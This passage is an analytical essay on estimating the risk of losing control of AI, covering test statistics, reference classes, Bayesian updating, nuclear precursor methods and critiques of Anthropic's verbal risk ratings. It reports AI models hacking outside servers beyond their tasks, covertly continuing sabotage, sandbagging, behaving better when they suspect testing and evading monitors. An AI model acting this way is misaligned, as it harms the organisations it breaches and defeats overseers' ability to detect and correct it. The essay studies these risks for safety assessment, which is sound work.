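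Successive AI systems are not comparable trials, because their abilities differ. If developers have released 50 advanced models without a catastrophic loss of control, the formula gives an upper bound of 5.8% per model, but the risk from a more capable model may be higher. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) states that AI systems still lack the abilities needed for a loss of control with no clear path back. If so, none of the 50 releases tested whether people can control a system that is capable of escaping for good. With no relevant trials, the formula's upper bound is 100%.

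Engineers who test safety software have a milder version of this problem. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains that if a nuclear reactor's protection software fails a test, engineers take it offline, fix it and begin a new series of tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that the machine-learning core of a self-driving car keeps changing, which changes the failures the car's safety system has to catch. AI developers often change much more between models, and give new models harder work and more access.

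The trials may also be too similar to one another. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that engineers who assume tests are independent can become far too confident. For someone who doubts that the tests are independent, confidence in the software rises at first as safe tests accumulate, but can then fall towards zero, because a very long run of successes may be a sign that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions. This effect disappears if the software is simple enough that it might contain no faults, which is hard to believe of a large AI model.

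The formula is more useful for parts of a pathway that people can repeat. If a company plants 1,000 attacks and its monitor catches them all, the monitor probably misses no more than 0.3% of attacks like those. The company still has to show that a real attack would resemble the planted ones.

### Comparing AI with other events

Forecasters who have no direct record of the kind of event they want to predict often use a reference class, a group of similar past events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Freitas-Groff collected several reference classes for superhuman AI. They give a probability between one in 10,000 and one in six that AI will cause human extinction by 2070, depending on how one interprets and combines them.

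| Reference class | Lowest figure | Highest figure | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that meet a newly capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Known threats to human survival, such as asteroids | 0% | 0.06% | 0.005% |

Choices within a reference class can affect the estimate as much as the choice of class. About half of all species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived, which gives an estimate of 50% if humans are the only relevant example of a newly intelligent species. Averaged over the eight species of great ape, the estimate is about 6%, because Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven. Averaged over the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.1%.

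The figures for inventions have a different weakness. No invention has wiped out humanity, so they depend heavily on the prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), and on how many past inventions count as threatening. Freitas-Groff acknowledges both problems. The overall average also depends on the kind of mean, as it did for Bates. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean about 0.03%.

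Freitas-Groff describes these figures as risks by 2070, but the method is based on what superhuman AI would do in its first 50 years. The figures therefore seem to be conditional on somebody building it. A reader who thinks that is only 50% likely would roughly halve the figures.

Extinction is also narrower than loss of control. Freitas-Groff separately estimated that superhuman AI would control between 5% and 60% of the resources humans have now. This is an expected share, so 20% could mean that AI is certain to control a fifth of those resources, or that it has a one-in-five chance of controlling all of them. Freitas-Groff expects the probability of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment, to fall between the estimates for extinction and control of resources.

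Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep offering comparisons that suit it. Freitas-Groff replies that some comparisons are still more plausible than others, and that the exercise shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. Someone who thinks the risk is well above 10%, for example, probably puts a lot of weight on what humans did to other animals. This helps people see where they disagree, but it doesn't establish which comparison is right.

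### How far evidence should move an estimate

Freitas-Groff suggests starting with a reference class and then adjusting the odds in light of other arguments. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. The size of the adjustment is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

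new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI systems will escape human control. A test then produces a result that is three times as likely if they will escape as if they won't. The analyst's odds of escape rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability to 25%.

People whose estimates start far apart will stay far apart after seeing the same evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of three would raise these to 43% and 0.36%. Raising the sceptics' median to 20% would take a ratio of about 208.

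The rule also means that anyone who would raise their estimate after an incident must lower it somewhat if none occurs. If the analyst thinks a serious incident this year is 90% likely in a world where AI will escape control and 50% likely in one where it won't, an incident should raise the 10% estimate to about 17%, and a year without one should lower it to about 2%.

The arithmetic is easy, but the likelihood ratio is hard to justify. A doctor can justify one by giving the same test to people with and without a disease. If 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people test positive, the ratio for a positive result is three. AI researchers can't do this because they have no groups of civilisations that lost control of AI and that kept it to compare.

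Researchers could partly measure how much a test result should change a risk estimate by training some models to hide a harmful aim, leaving other models alone, and counting how often the test flags each kind. The ratio of the two rates would show how much a flag should change the odds that a model has a hidden aim. But an aim that researchers planted may be easier to detect than one that arose by accident, and a model with a hidden aim may still never escape control.

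For now, the ratio for loss of control is another subjective judgment. Specialists can defend their choices, but they may reasonably choose very different values. If an analyst can only show that the ratio lies between 1 and 10, the 10% estimate could stay the same or rise to as much as 53%. Publishing the starting estimate and the ratio separately lets readers replace either one.

### Testing what a system can do

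Capability tests give much stronger evidence when a model succeeds than when it fails. A model that copies itself to another server in a test can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found a way to bring it out.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues conclude that current tests can't rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed GPT-4o's tendency to flatter and agree with people excessively, which led it to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour.

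The value of a reassuring result depends on how often the test would miss the problem. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a model can copy itself, and the test would reveal this ability 80% of the time if it existed. If the model fails to copy itself in the test, the probability falls to about 8%. But if the model might be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), the test may reveal the ability only 40% of the time, and the same result lowers the probability only to about 20%.

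Researchers have shown that models have some of the abilities involved in a loss of control, such as carrying out parts of the process of copying themselves. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues treat this as early evidence about those abilities, not as evidence that a model could complete the whole pathway to a loss of control. They describe assessing this risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science.

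### Testing what a system tends to do

Propensity is harder to measure, as tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview illustrate. Anthropic limited access to this model in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) summarises two kinds of test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The model did not spontaneously sabotage research tasks it was given. But when testers gave it a record in which sabotage was already under way, it continued the sabotage twice as often as its predecessors did, usually covertly.

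The doubled rate is conditional on the model already being partway into sabotage, so to find its effect on the overall risk, an analyst would have to multiply it by how often that happens during real work. If it happens once in a billion tasks, doubling the chance of continuing adds very little risk. The doubling matters more if attackers can put the model in that position deliberately, as Verma and Tkeshelashvili fear. The result could mean that the model was willing to sabotage the work, or only that it was continuing in the style of the text before it.

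A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, and that it always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it was suspicious in 29% of them, only the other 710 provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.3% to 0.4%.

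That would be a small correction if the suspicion were evenly spread, but Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that suspicion rose sharply in the situations most relevant to loss of control, including tests of whether the model resists shutdown. If a model is suspicious in 95% of 1,000 shutdown tests, only 50 of them count, and the upper bound is 5.8%.

Other evidence also suggests that short tests can miss important behaviour. Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before allowing wider internal use as an agent, and acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using it under monitoring. Nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions, and Anthropic described the final version as greatly improved.

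Better behaviour doesn't necessarily mean less risk. Anthropic compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Verma and Tkeshelashvili think this comparison wrongly treats the danger as something people choose to accept. Even if they are right, the risk rises by 50% if a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but each episode is three times as likely to cause serious harm.

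### Combining tests into a score

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, proposed combining many tests into a single score. They calculate it from three averages, each between 0 and 1:

score = misaligned motive × harm-enabling capability × monitoring evasion

The averages cover 13 aspects of behaviour, such as power-seeking, cyber capability and deception, which the researchers measured with 29 tasks. They multiply the averages because they think control is at risk only when all three factors are present. The 13 models they compared scored between 0.06 and 0.17.

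They then checked the score against 400 test cases in closed environments. The cases came from 20 scenarios, such as one in which an agent might shut down a rival program to free up memory. A case counted as a failure only if the agent took the harmful action and another AI model, acting as a monitor, missed it.

Models with higher scores tended to fail more often. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. When each model's result in each scenario was compared separately, the correlation was 0.57 overall and between 0.51 and 0.64 within the four groups of scenarios. Based on the squared correlations, the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models' average failure rates, but only about a third of the variation between results in individual scenarios.

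Thirteen models is also a small sample. Even if the models were independent, a standard calculation would give a 95% range of about 0.54 to 0.95 for the main correlation. Five belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

The score can still help developers find weaknesses. One Qwen model failed in 32% of the cases. Training it against the motives on which it scored worst reduced this to 25%, and telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect as well reduced it to 22%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 failed less often than Google's Gemini 3 Pro although their capabilities were similar, which suggests that capability alone doesn't explain how often a model fails.

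But a score of 0.17 combines very different measurements, including accuracy on science questions and a preference for text written by AI, so it doesn't mean a 17% chance of losing control. One of the tasks for "misaligned motive" measures how often a model asks for clarification when a request is ambiguous, which most users would consider helpful.

The failure rates aren't probabilities of losing control. Some prompts pushed the agent towards the harmful action, and in one case the instructions told it to keep a secret copy of dangerous code. An agent that complied may have been obeying the prompt rather than pursuing its own aim. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario from one aspect of each factor in the score, so the scenarios share the score's assumptions about how control fails. They acknowledge that researchers still need more realistic simulations.

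To apply the 32% failure rate outside the laboratory, an analyst would need to know how often agents encounter situations like those tested. If one real task in 10,000 resembles the scenarios, the Qwen model would fail in about three tasks per 100,000. If one in a million does, the rate would be about three per ten million. The analyst would then have to estimate how often such a failure leads to anything worse.

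### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models caused harm outside the laboratory. According to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

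*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* distinguishes incidents, which result in a loss, from near misses, which could have resulted in one under different conditions. The hacks were incidents for the organisations whose systems the models entered. They were also precursors to a catastrophic loss of control, meaning that they form part of a pathway that could lead to one, though none followed.

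These incidents are strong evidence about capability because they show that AI models can break into other organisations' systems while going beyond their assigned tasks. They are weaker evidence about propensity. Some observers noted that people had disabled some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use.

The effect of these incidents on an estimate of catastrophic risk depends on what people expected beforehand. Someone who thinks humans will lose control of AI would have expected such incidents. Someone who thinks capable models will sometimes cause damage but developers will learn to prevent it might have expected them too. If the incidents were almost certain on both views, the likelihood ratio is close to one and neither person should change their estimate much. Someone who was confident that models would stay within their assigned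 tasks has more reason to revise their estimate.

Counting the incidents separately could also exaggerate their importance. If the cases at three companies each had a likelihood ratio of two and were independent, the combined ratio would be eight, which would raise a 10% estimate to 47%. If they all had the same cause, such as companies testing powerful models with weak safeguards, the combined ratio might be little more than two, which would raise the estimate to about 18%.

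The incidents also do not provide a rate. Three breaches would be alarming if they came from 1,000 test runs, but would suggest that such behaviour is very rare if they came from a billion. To estimate the rate, an analyst needs the total number of runs and some idea of how many breaches nobody noticed.

Future events may also be hard to interpret. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies devoted more time to safeguards. If no takeover happens, that will be only weak evidence that he was wrong, because he said only that agents might be able to do it, and companies may have acted on his warning.

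### How nuclear regulators use precursors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for estimating probabilities from precursors, which are events that could have been part of an accident. It started its precursor programme in 1979, soon after the accident at Three Mile Island and after Lewis's review group had called for more use of operating data. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, explains that analysts select precursors, place them on an event tree, and calculate the chance that the remaining barriers would also have failed.

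Suppose a reactor loses its main supply of cooling water. If the backup pumps fail once in every 200 attempts to use them, and operators then fail to restore cooling one time in ten, the chance of core damage is:

1/200 × 1/10 = 1/2,000

The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if this chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000 (*Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description*, 2024). It does a similar calculation when equipment was out of order but nothing else went wrong. The equivalent for an AI company would be discovering that a monitor had been switched off for two weeks, even if no agent misbehaved during that time.

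Estimates based on precursors can differ greatly from earlier theoretical ones. Analysts searched about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors to severe core damage, from which they estimated a rate of 2.3 cases per 1,000 reactor-years. This was about 46 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for a meltdown, though the two events are defined slightly differently. For 1980 and 1981, after regulators had ordered many improvements, the estimate fell to 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. There were still 58 precursors in those two years, but they tended not to bring plants as close to severe core damage, which a simple count would not have shown.

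An analyst who tried this with the 2026 AI incidents would not know how likely the remaining barriers were to fail, because the incidents don't show it. After a model breaks into another organisation's servers, four things could still prevent a catastrophe: the organisation may notice, the developer may shut the model down, the model may be unable to keep itself running, or it may have no aim that requires lasting control. If each barrier fails one time in ten once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, but if each fails half the time, it is one in 16.

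Nuclear analysts estimated the failure rates of their barriers by dividing the number of failures by the number of times the equipment had to work, in tests or real events. They could do this because plants must report such failures by law and the NRC has inspectors at each plant. In 2023, plants submitted 138 reports, of which 19 led to further analysis, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2023 Annual Report* (2024). Nobody has a comparable record for the barriers against losing control of AI.

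AI models also change too quickly for this kind of record to build up easily. Sattison explains that a risk model for a single plant may have too little data, while one for all plants may reveal little about any one of them. The NRC's analysts compromised by grouping plants with similar designs. An AI company could group similar models, but it may replace them before it has enough data, and the next ones may be better at evading the same safeguards.

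Companies can start measuring how reliable some safety barriers are. If a company runs 2,000 shutdown drills and four fail, it can estimate a failure rate of 0.2% for agents that don't resist. To estimate catastrophic risk, it needs the failure rate for an agent that has already evaded the monitor and is trying to stay on, which drills with cooperative agents can't measure.

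## Reporting the risk in words and bands

Companies that test their models for dangerous behaviour usually report the risk in words. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment of its models as "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August. Readers can tell that the company thought the risk had risen, but not whether it meant a rise from 0.01% to 0.1% or from 2% to 10%.

### What readers take the words to mean

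In 1951, American intelligence analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the report, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what odds he had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which alarmed the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

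They had agreed on a phrase but meant different levels of danger by it. Kent proposed giving common phrases fixed probability ranges, such as 63% to 87% for "probable" and 2% to 12% for "almost certainly not".

Defining probability words doesn't ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people to read sentences from IPCC reports and estimate the probability each one conveyed. They published a study of just over 200 volunteers in 2009 and one covering 24 countries and 17 languages in 2014. People's estimates were typically closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions. Their estimates matched the definitions better when the sentence gave the numerical range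 next to the words.

In the 2009 study, people's interpretations also varied with their views on climate change. Views on AI could easily have a similar effect. Someone who thinks the danger is science fiction and someone who expects disaster can both read "very low but not negligible" as support for what they already believe.

Readers can't safely borrow a definition from another field either:

| Where the phrase appears | Phrase | Meaning |
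|---|---|---|
| US intelligence reports | Very unlikely | 5% to 20% |
| IPCC reports | Very unlikely | Below 10% |
| European medicine leaflets | Very rare side effect | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 users |

Readers could take "very low" to mean a risk of 10% on the intelligence scale or 1 in 20,000 on the medicine scale, a 2,000-fold difference.

### Different risks in the same box

A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each box has a rating, often shown as a colour. Suppose an AI company uses this matrix for accidents its agents could cause:

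| Chance in a year | Loss under $1 million | Loss of $1–100 million | Loss over $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% | Medium | High | High |
| 1% to 10% | Low | Medium | High |
| Under 1% | Low | Low | Medium |

An accident with a 9% chance of happening and a cost of $90 million is rated "medium", and so is one with a 1.1% chance and a cost of $1.5 million. But the expected loss (chance multiplied by cost) is $8.1 million for the first and $16,500 for the second.

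The matrix can also rank risks in the wrong order. An 11% chance of a $1.1 million bill for wasted computing is "high", with an expected loss of $121,000. A 0.9% chance of a $90 million factory shutdown is "low", but its expected loss is $810,000, nearly seven times as much. Kaplan and Garrick warned against judging risks only by probability times loss, but anyone who gives extra weight to large losses has even more reason to rank the shutdown first.

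Louis Anthony Cox analysed both problems in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When the more severe hazards are less likely, following the ratings can be worse than choosing at random. In one of his examples, likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1 and are each divided at 0.5, and each hazard's likelihood is 0.75 minus its severity. A hazard that scores 0.375 on both is rated "low", and multiplying the two scores gives 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 is rated "medium", but its product is 0.065. Every "medium" hazard in this set has a smaller product than every "low" one.

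Loss of control probably fits this pattern, since minor incidents are common and a permanent loss of control would be rare. The top severity band is also too broad for this risk. In the company's matrix, a 0.5% chance of losing $200 million and a 0.5% chance of human extinction are both "medium".

Narrower bands and more severity levels would reduce these errors, and a matrix lets a manager see many hazards at once. But an analyst who can place a hazard in the 1% to 10% band already has a numerical range and can report it alongside the rating.

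### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic has published the longest series of verbal ratings for risks close to loss of control. The event it rates has changed several times.

| Date | Main subject | Event rated | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Misaligned actions substantially enable a catastrophe | Very low but not negligible |
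| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Misaligned actions substantially enable a significantly harmful outcome | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "Alignment risk" | Very low |
| August 2026 | Anthropic's models generally | Harm from misalignment in high-stakes situations | Low |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | "Misalignment risk" | Low |

None of these headline ratings comes with a probability or a time period. They describe the risk from current models and uses, so a reader can't tell whether "very low" covers the next six months or everything that could eventually follow from using the model.

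In the pilot report, Anthropic (2025) rated what it called "sabotage risk". It considered loss of control a somewhat narrower set of outcomes, which it expected to come about through sabotage. The rating is therefore at best an upper limit on the risk that Opus 4 would contribute to a loss of control. Anthropic based the rating on three claims: the model was unreliable at complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The company then examined nine pathways, such as a model planting flaws in code for its successors to exploit, and graded the reasons for reassurance about each as strong, moderate or weak. It gave no probability because its staff didn't understand the pathways well enough to agree on a precise one.

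METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the pilot with access to unpublished material. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with the rating but thought some of Anthropic's conclusions might be overconfident. In particular, it thought Opus 4 might be able to do some misaligned reasoning "instinctively", without writing anything that would reveal it. METR called the catastrophic risk "low" in its summary and "very low" later in the review, a discrepancy that would be obvious if it had used percentages.

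#### The February 2026 report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reached almost the same conclusion for Opus 4.6, although some of the reasons for reassurance had become weaker. Anthropic lowered its grade for monitoring from strong to moderate for the pathway in which a model copies itself to an outside server and keeps running there, and from moderate to weak for sabotage of decisions inside a major government. In 2025 it thought a model deliberately doing poor work was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a piece of safety research, and in 2026 it raised that limit to quadruple.

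None of the grades for monitoring or lack of propensity rose. Anthropic improved its automated monitors, though, and dropped a pathway about leaking company information, which had been the hardest to rule out but the furthest from catastrophe. The overall risk may well have stayed within the range Anthropic meant by "very low". But if that range covers everything below 1%, the risk could have grown ninetyfold, from 0.01% to 0.9%, without changing the rating.

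The report's one prominent percentage describes how severe sabotage would be, not how likely it is. Anthropic was mainly concerned with sabotage that would greatly increase the chance of a global catastrophe, for example by 50% or more in relative terms. A 50% increase would raise a 4% chance to 6%.

Anthropic applied its verdict both to the risk its models add on top of the risk from other companies and to the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and safeguards. Neither is the total risk from AI, which also depends on companies with worse safeguards.

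METR agreed with the rating for Opus 4.6 in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), but was uncertain about one of the four claims behind it, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. METR was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this record is weaker evidence about more capable successors.

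METR was more critical of another "very low" rating in the February report, for the risk that AI would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer on offer was "less than 50%". Five people initially chose something else, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. One never answered the question directly, and the final answer of the other 15 participants was "less than 50%".

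METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that these answers are compatible with any probability from 0% to 50%. It recommends adding an option for less than 1%, or letting employees enter any percentage. The survey was also about a capability, so turning its result into a rating of catastrophic risk requires further argument. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and the model's record in public use, but would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's original evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication but didn't remove anything.

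#### Mythos Preview and later models

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) considers separately whether Mythos Preview would attempt a harmful action and whether the attempt would succeed despite monitoring and security. This resembles a two-step probability calculation, but Anthropic answered both questions in words. It considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far. It also found the model much better than earlier models at getting around restrictions, and staff were giving it more autonomy.

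Two changes to the event Anthropic assessed complicate the comparison with earlier models. Anthropic broadened the event from a "catastrophic" outcome to a "significantly harmful" one, and narrowed it by excluding honest mistakes, which the February report had included. The change in severity may be mostly one of wording, since Anthropic again gave a 50% increase in the chance of a global catastrophe as an example of the harm it meant.

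A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examines Anthropic's claim that its tests would probably have detected a coherently misaligned Mythos Preview. Its author thinks such tests aren't yet critical, because models this capable seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. On that view, the "very low" rating depends mainly on what people believed before testing the model, and an equally reassuring test of a much more capable model would not justify the same rating.

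Anthropic rated several later models by comparing them with earlier ones. It kept the Mythos Preview rating for Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares it with Claude Fable 5, then the company's most capable generally available model. Opus 5 wasn't more capable overall and showed no new worrying alignment properties, so Anthropic gave it the same "very low" rating.

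This makes sense if the earlier rating was right, but any mistake in it would carry over to Opus 5. Fable 5's rating was briefly unclear because the summary of its system card listed it as "low" and the main text as "very low". Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June.

In August, Anthropic raised its general rating from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The September rating for Opus 5.5 was also "low". This is higher than the rating in the Opus 5 system card, but the two ratings don't show which model is safer, because Anthropic had raised its general rating before releasing Opus 5.5, partly because of what older models had done.

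Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August report moderately reassuring because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it revealed and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all. One of those mistakes shows how much a rating can depend on a safeguard working as described. In February, Anthropic had listed filters that block help with biological weapons among its reasons for rating that risk "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters hadn't been running on the platforms Anthropic used to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms over 11 months. Part of the argument for the February rating was therefore wrong, though the rating itself may still have been right.

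### Capability levels at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind mainly report whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels. "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and "critical" capability could create new ones. The framework applies these levels to biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It treats abilities more directly related to loss of control, such as self-replication and undermining safeguards, as areas for further research.

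Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework addresses loss of control more directly. One of its levels concerns models that understand their situation and can act stealthily. A model reaches this level when the company can't rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control if no extra precautions were taken.

These thresholds have an advantage over Anthropic's ratings because researchers can test a capability more directly than they can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. But they leave out how likely a model is to use the capability and how well safeguards would stop it. The phrase "can't rule out" also depends on an unstated probability, since one person might consider a risk ruled out at 1% and another only below one in a million.

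### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. Reviewers can then look for defeaters, which are reasons a claim might be false or might not support the next one.

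The main claim of a safety case for an AI model might be that a company can use the model internally without an unacceptable risk of losing control. The company could argue that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it wouldn't try. Anthropic used all three kinds of argument in its pilot, but said in a summary that it was describing the existing level of risk rather than presenting a safety case. A safety case also has to argue that the risk is acceptable.

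A company can express its confidence in a safety case by estimating how likely each claim is to be true. Suppose the argument needs four claims and each has a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. That chance could be as high as 95% if the claims tend to fail together, and it is 80% if no two ever do.

The remaining 19% in the independent case is the chance that the argument fails, not the chance of catastrophe. A model might lack dangerous goals even if the company's argument for that claim is poor. To estimate the chance of catastrophe from the 19%, a reader can use the correction that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg proposed.

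Anthropic was "reasonably confident" in its pilot assessment. Suppose that means 90%, that "very low" means 0.1%, and that the risk would be 5% if the assessment were wrong. The overall risk is then:

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 5% = 0.59%

This is about six times the stated risk, so a company that reports only "very low" omits what may be the larger part of its estimate.

Steve Barrett, Simon Mylius and colleagues tried to quantify confidence in a safety case about cyberattacks in *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025). They found this difficult, but thought that producing the numbers could improve the argument. That is a good reason for a company to try this even if it doesn't trust the final percentage.

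### Divided experts and missing evidence

Official scientific reviews also use words, often to describe disagreement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and some gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe.

This description shows a disagreement that a single average would hide, but it omits the size of each group and the period the experts had in mind. Like Kent's "serious possibility", "modest" and "likely" can mean different probabilities to different people, so two experts in the same group could disagree more than two in different groups.

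A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found more evidence of relevant capabilities, including the ability of models to tell tests from real use. It still judged the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would develop into a risk of losing control. It found that detailed threat modelling was lacking, as were estimates of the uncertainty about how these capabilities and tendencies will develop. Setting a threshold for mandatory safeguards is also difficult. Even if experts agreed on one, capabilities might combine in ways that make it hard to tell when a model has crossed it.

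Readers can mistake "insufficient evidence" for a low estimate. If the evidence can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 30% risk, the most accurate summary is the whole range. "Unproven" covers the same range, but readers who are used to ignoring unproven dangers may take it to mean a risk much closer to 1%.

### Words or numbers?

The main argument for verbal ratings is that they avoid false precision. If Anthropic had reported a 0.37% risk of sabotage, readers might have assumed that someone had measured it. Anthropic's long written arguments are also more useful than an unexplained percentage, because METR could examine each claim and say where it disagreed.

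A numerical estimate doesn't have to be precise. "Between one in 10,000 and one in 100" is very uncertain, but it still rules out 10%. Anthropic's staff couldn't agree on a probability in 2025, but they could have published each person's range. Nobody outside the company knows whether the staff who called the risk "very low" had similar probabilities in mind or, like Kent's colleagues, agreed on a phrase but meant different things by it.

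Reporting a forecast in words can also discard information that the forecaster has. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events and rounded them to broad categories like those in intelligence reports. The rounded forecasts were less accurate. This is good evidence that forecasters can make finer distinctions than those categories allow, at least for events such as elections and wars, whose outcomes they can check fairly soon. It doesn't show that anyone can distinguish a 2% risk of losing control of AI from a 3% risk.

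A verbal forecast also cannot be scored until someone decides what the words mean. This matters most for the smaller events that would come before a catastrophe. If in February Anthropic had published a probability that one of its models would break into an outside organisation by August, readers could have used the result to judge its next estimate. A forecast of 40% would have earned the company some trust, and one of 0.1% would have been a reason to doubt its other low figures.

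## Using an estimate to make a decision

A regulator deciding whether to allow an AI system may not need to know which estimate of the risk is right. Suppose specialists' estimates of the chance that the system causes a catastrophic loss of control range from 0.1% to 20%, and the regulator will tolerate no more than 0.01%. Every estimate exceeds that limit, so the regulator should refuse to allow the system without waiting for the specialists to agree. If the regulator would tolerate 5%, the decision depends on which estimate is right.

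The precision needed also depends on the options. In this invented example, a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A government can do nothing, spend $2 billion on safeguards that halve the risk, or stop the project, which costs $200 billion and removes the risk. The table gives the expected total cost of each option in billions of dollars.

| Risk if nobody acts | Do nothing | Require safeguards | Stop the project |
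|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 7 | 200 |
| 1% | 100 | 52 | 200 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,002 | 200 |

Safeguards are worth their cost if the risk is above 0.04%, and all the specialists think it is. Stopping the project is the cheapest option only if the risk is above about 4%. The government can therefore require safeguards now and keep investigating whether to stop the project. But it also has to know how well the safeguards work. If they removed only a hundredth of the risk, they would be worth their cost only if the risk were above 2%, and the specialists' estimates would no longer be enough to decide whether to require them.

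### Risk thresholds in nuclear power and aviation

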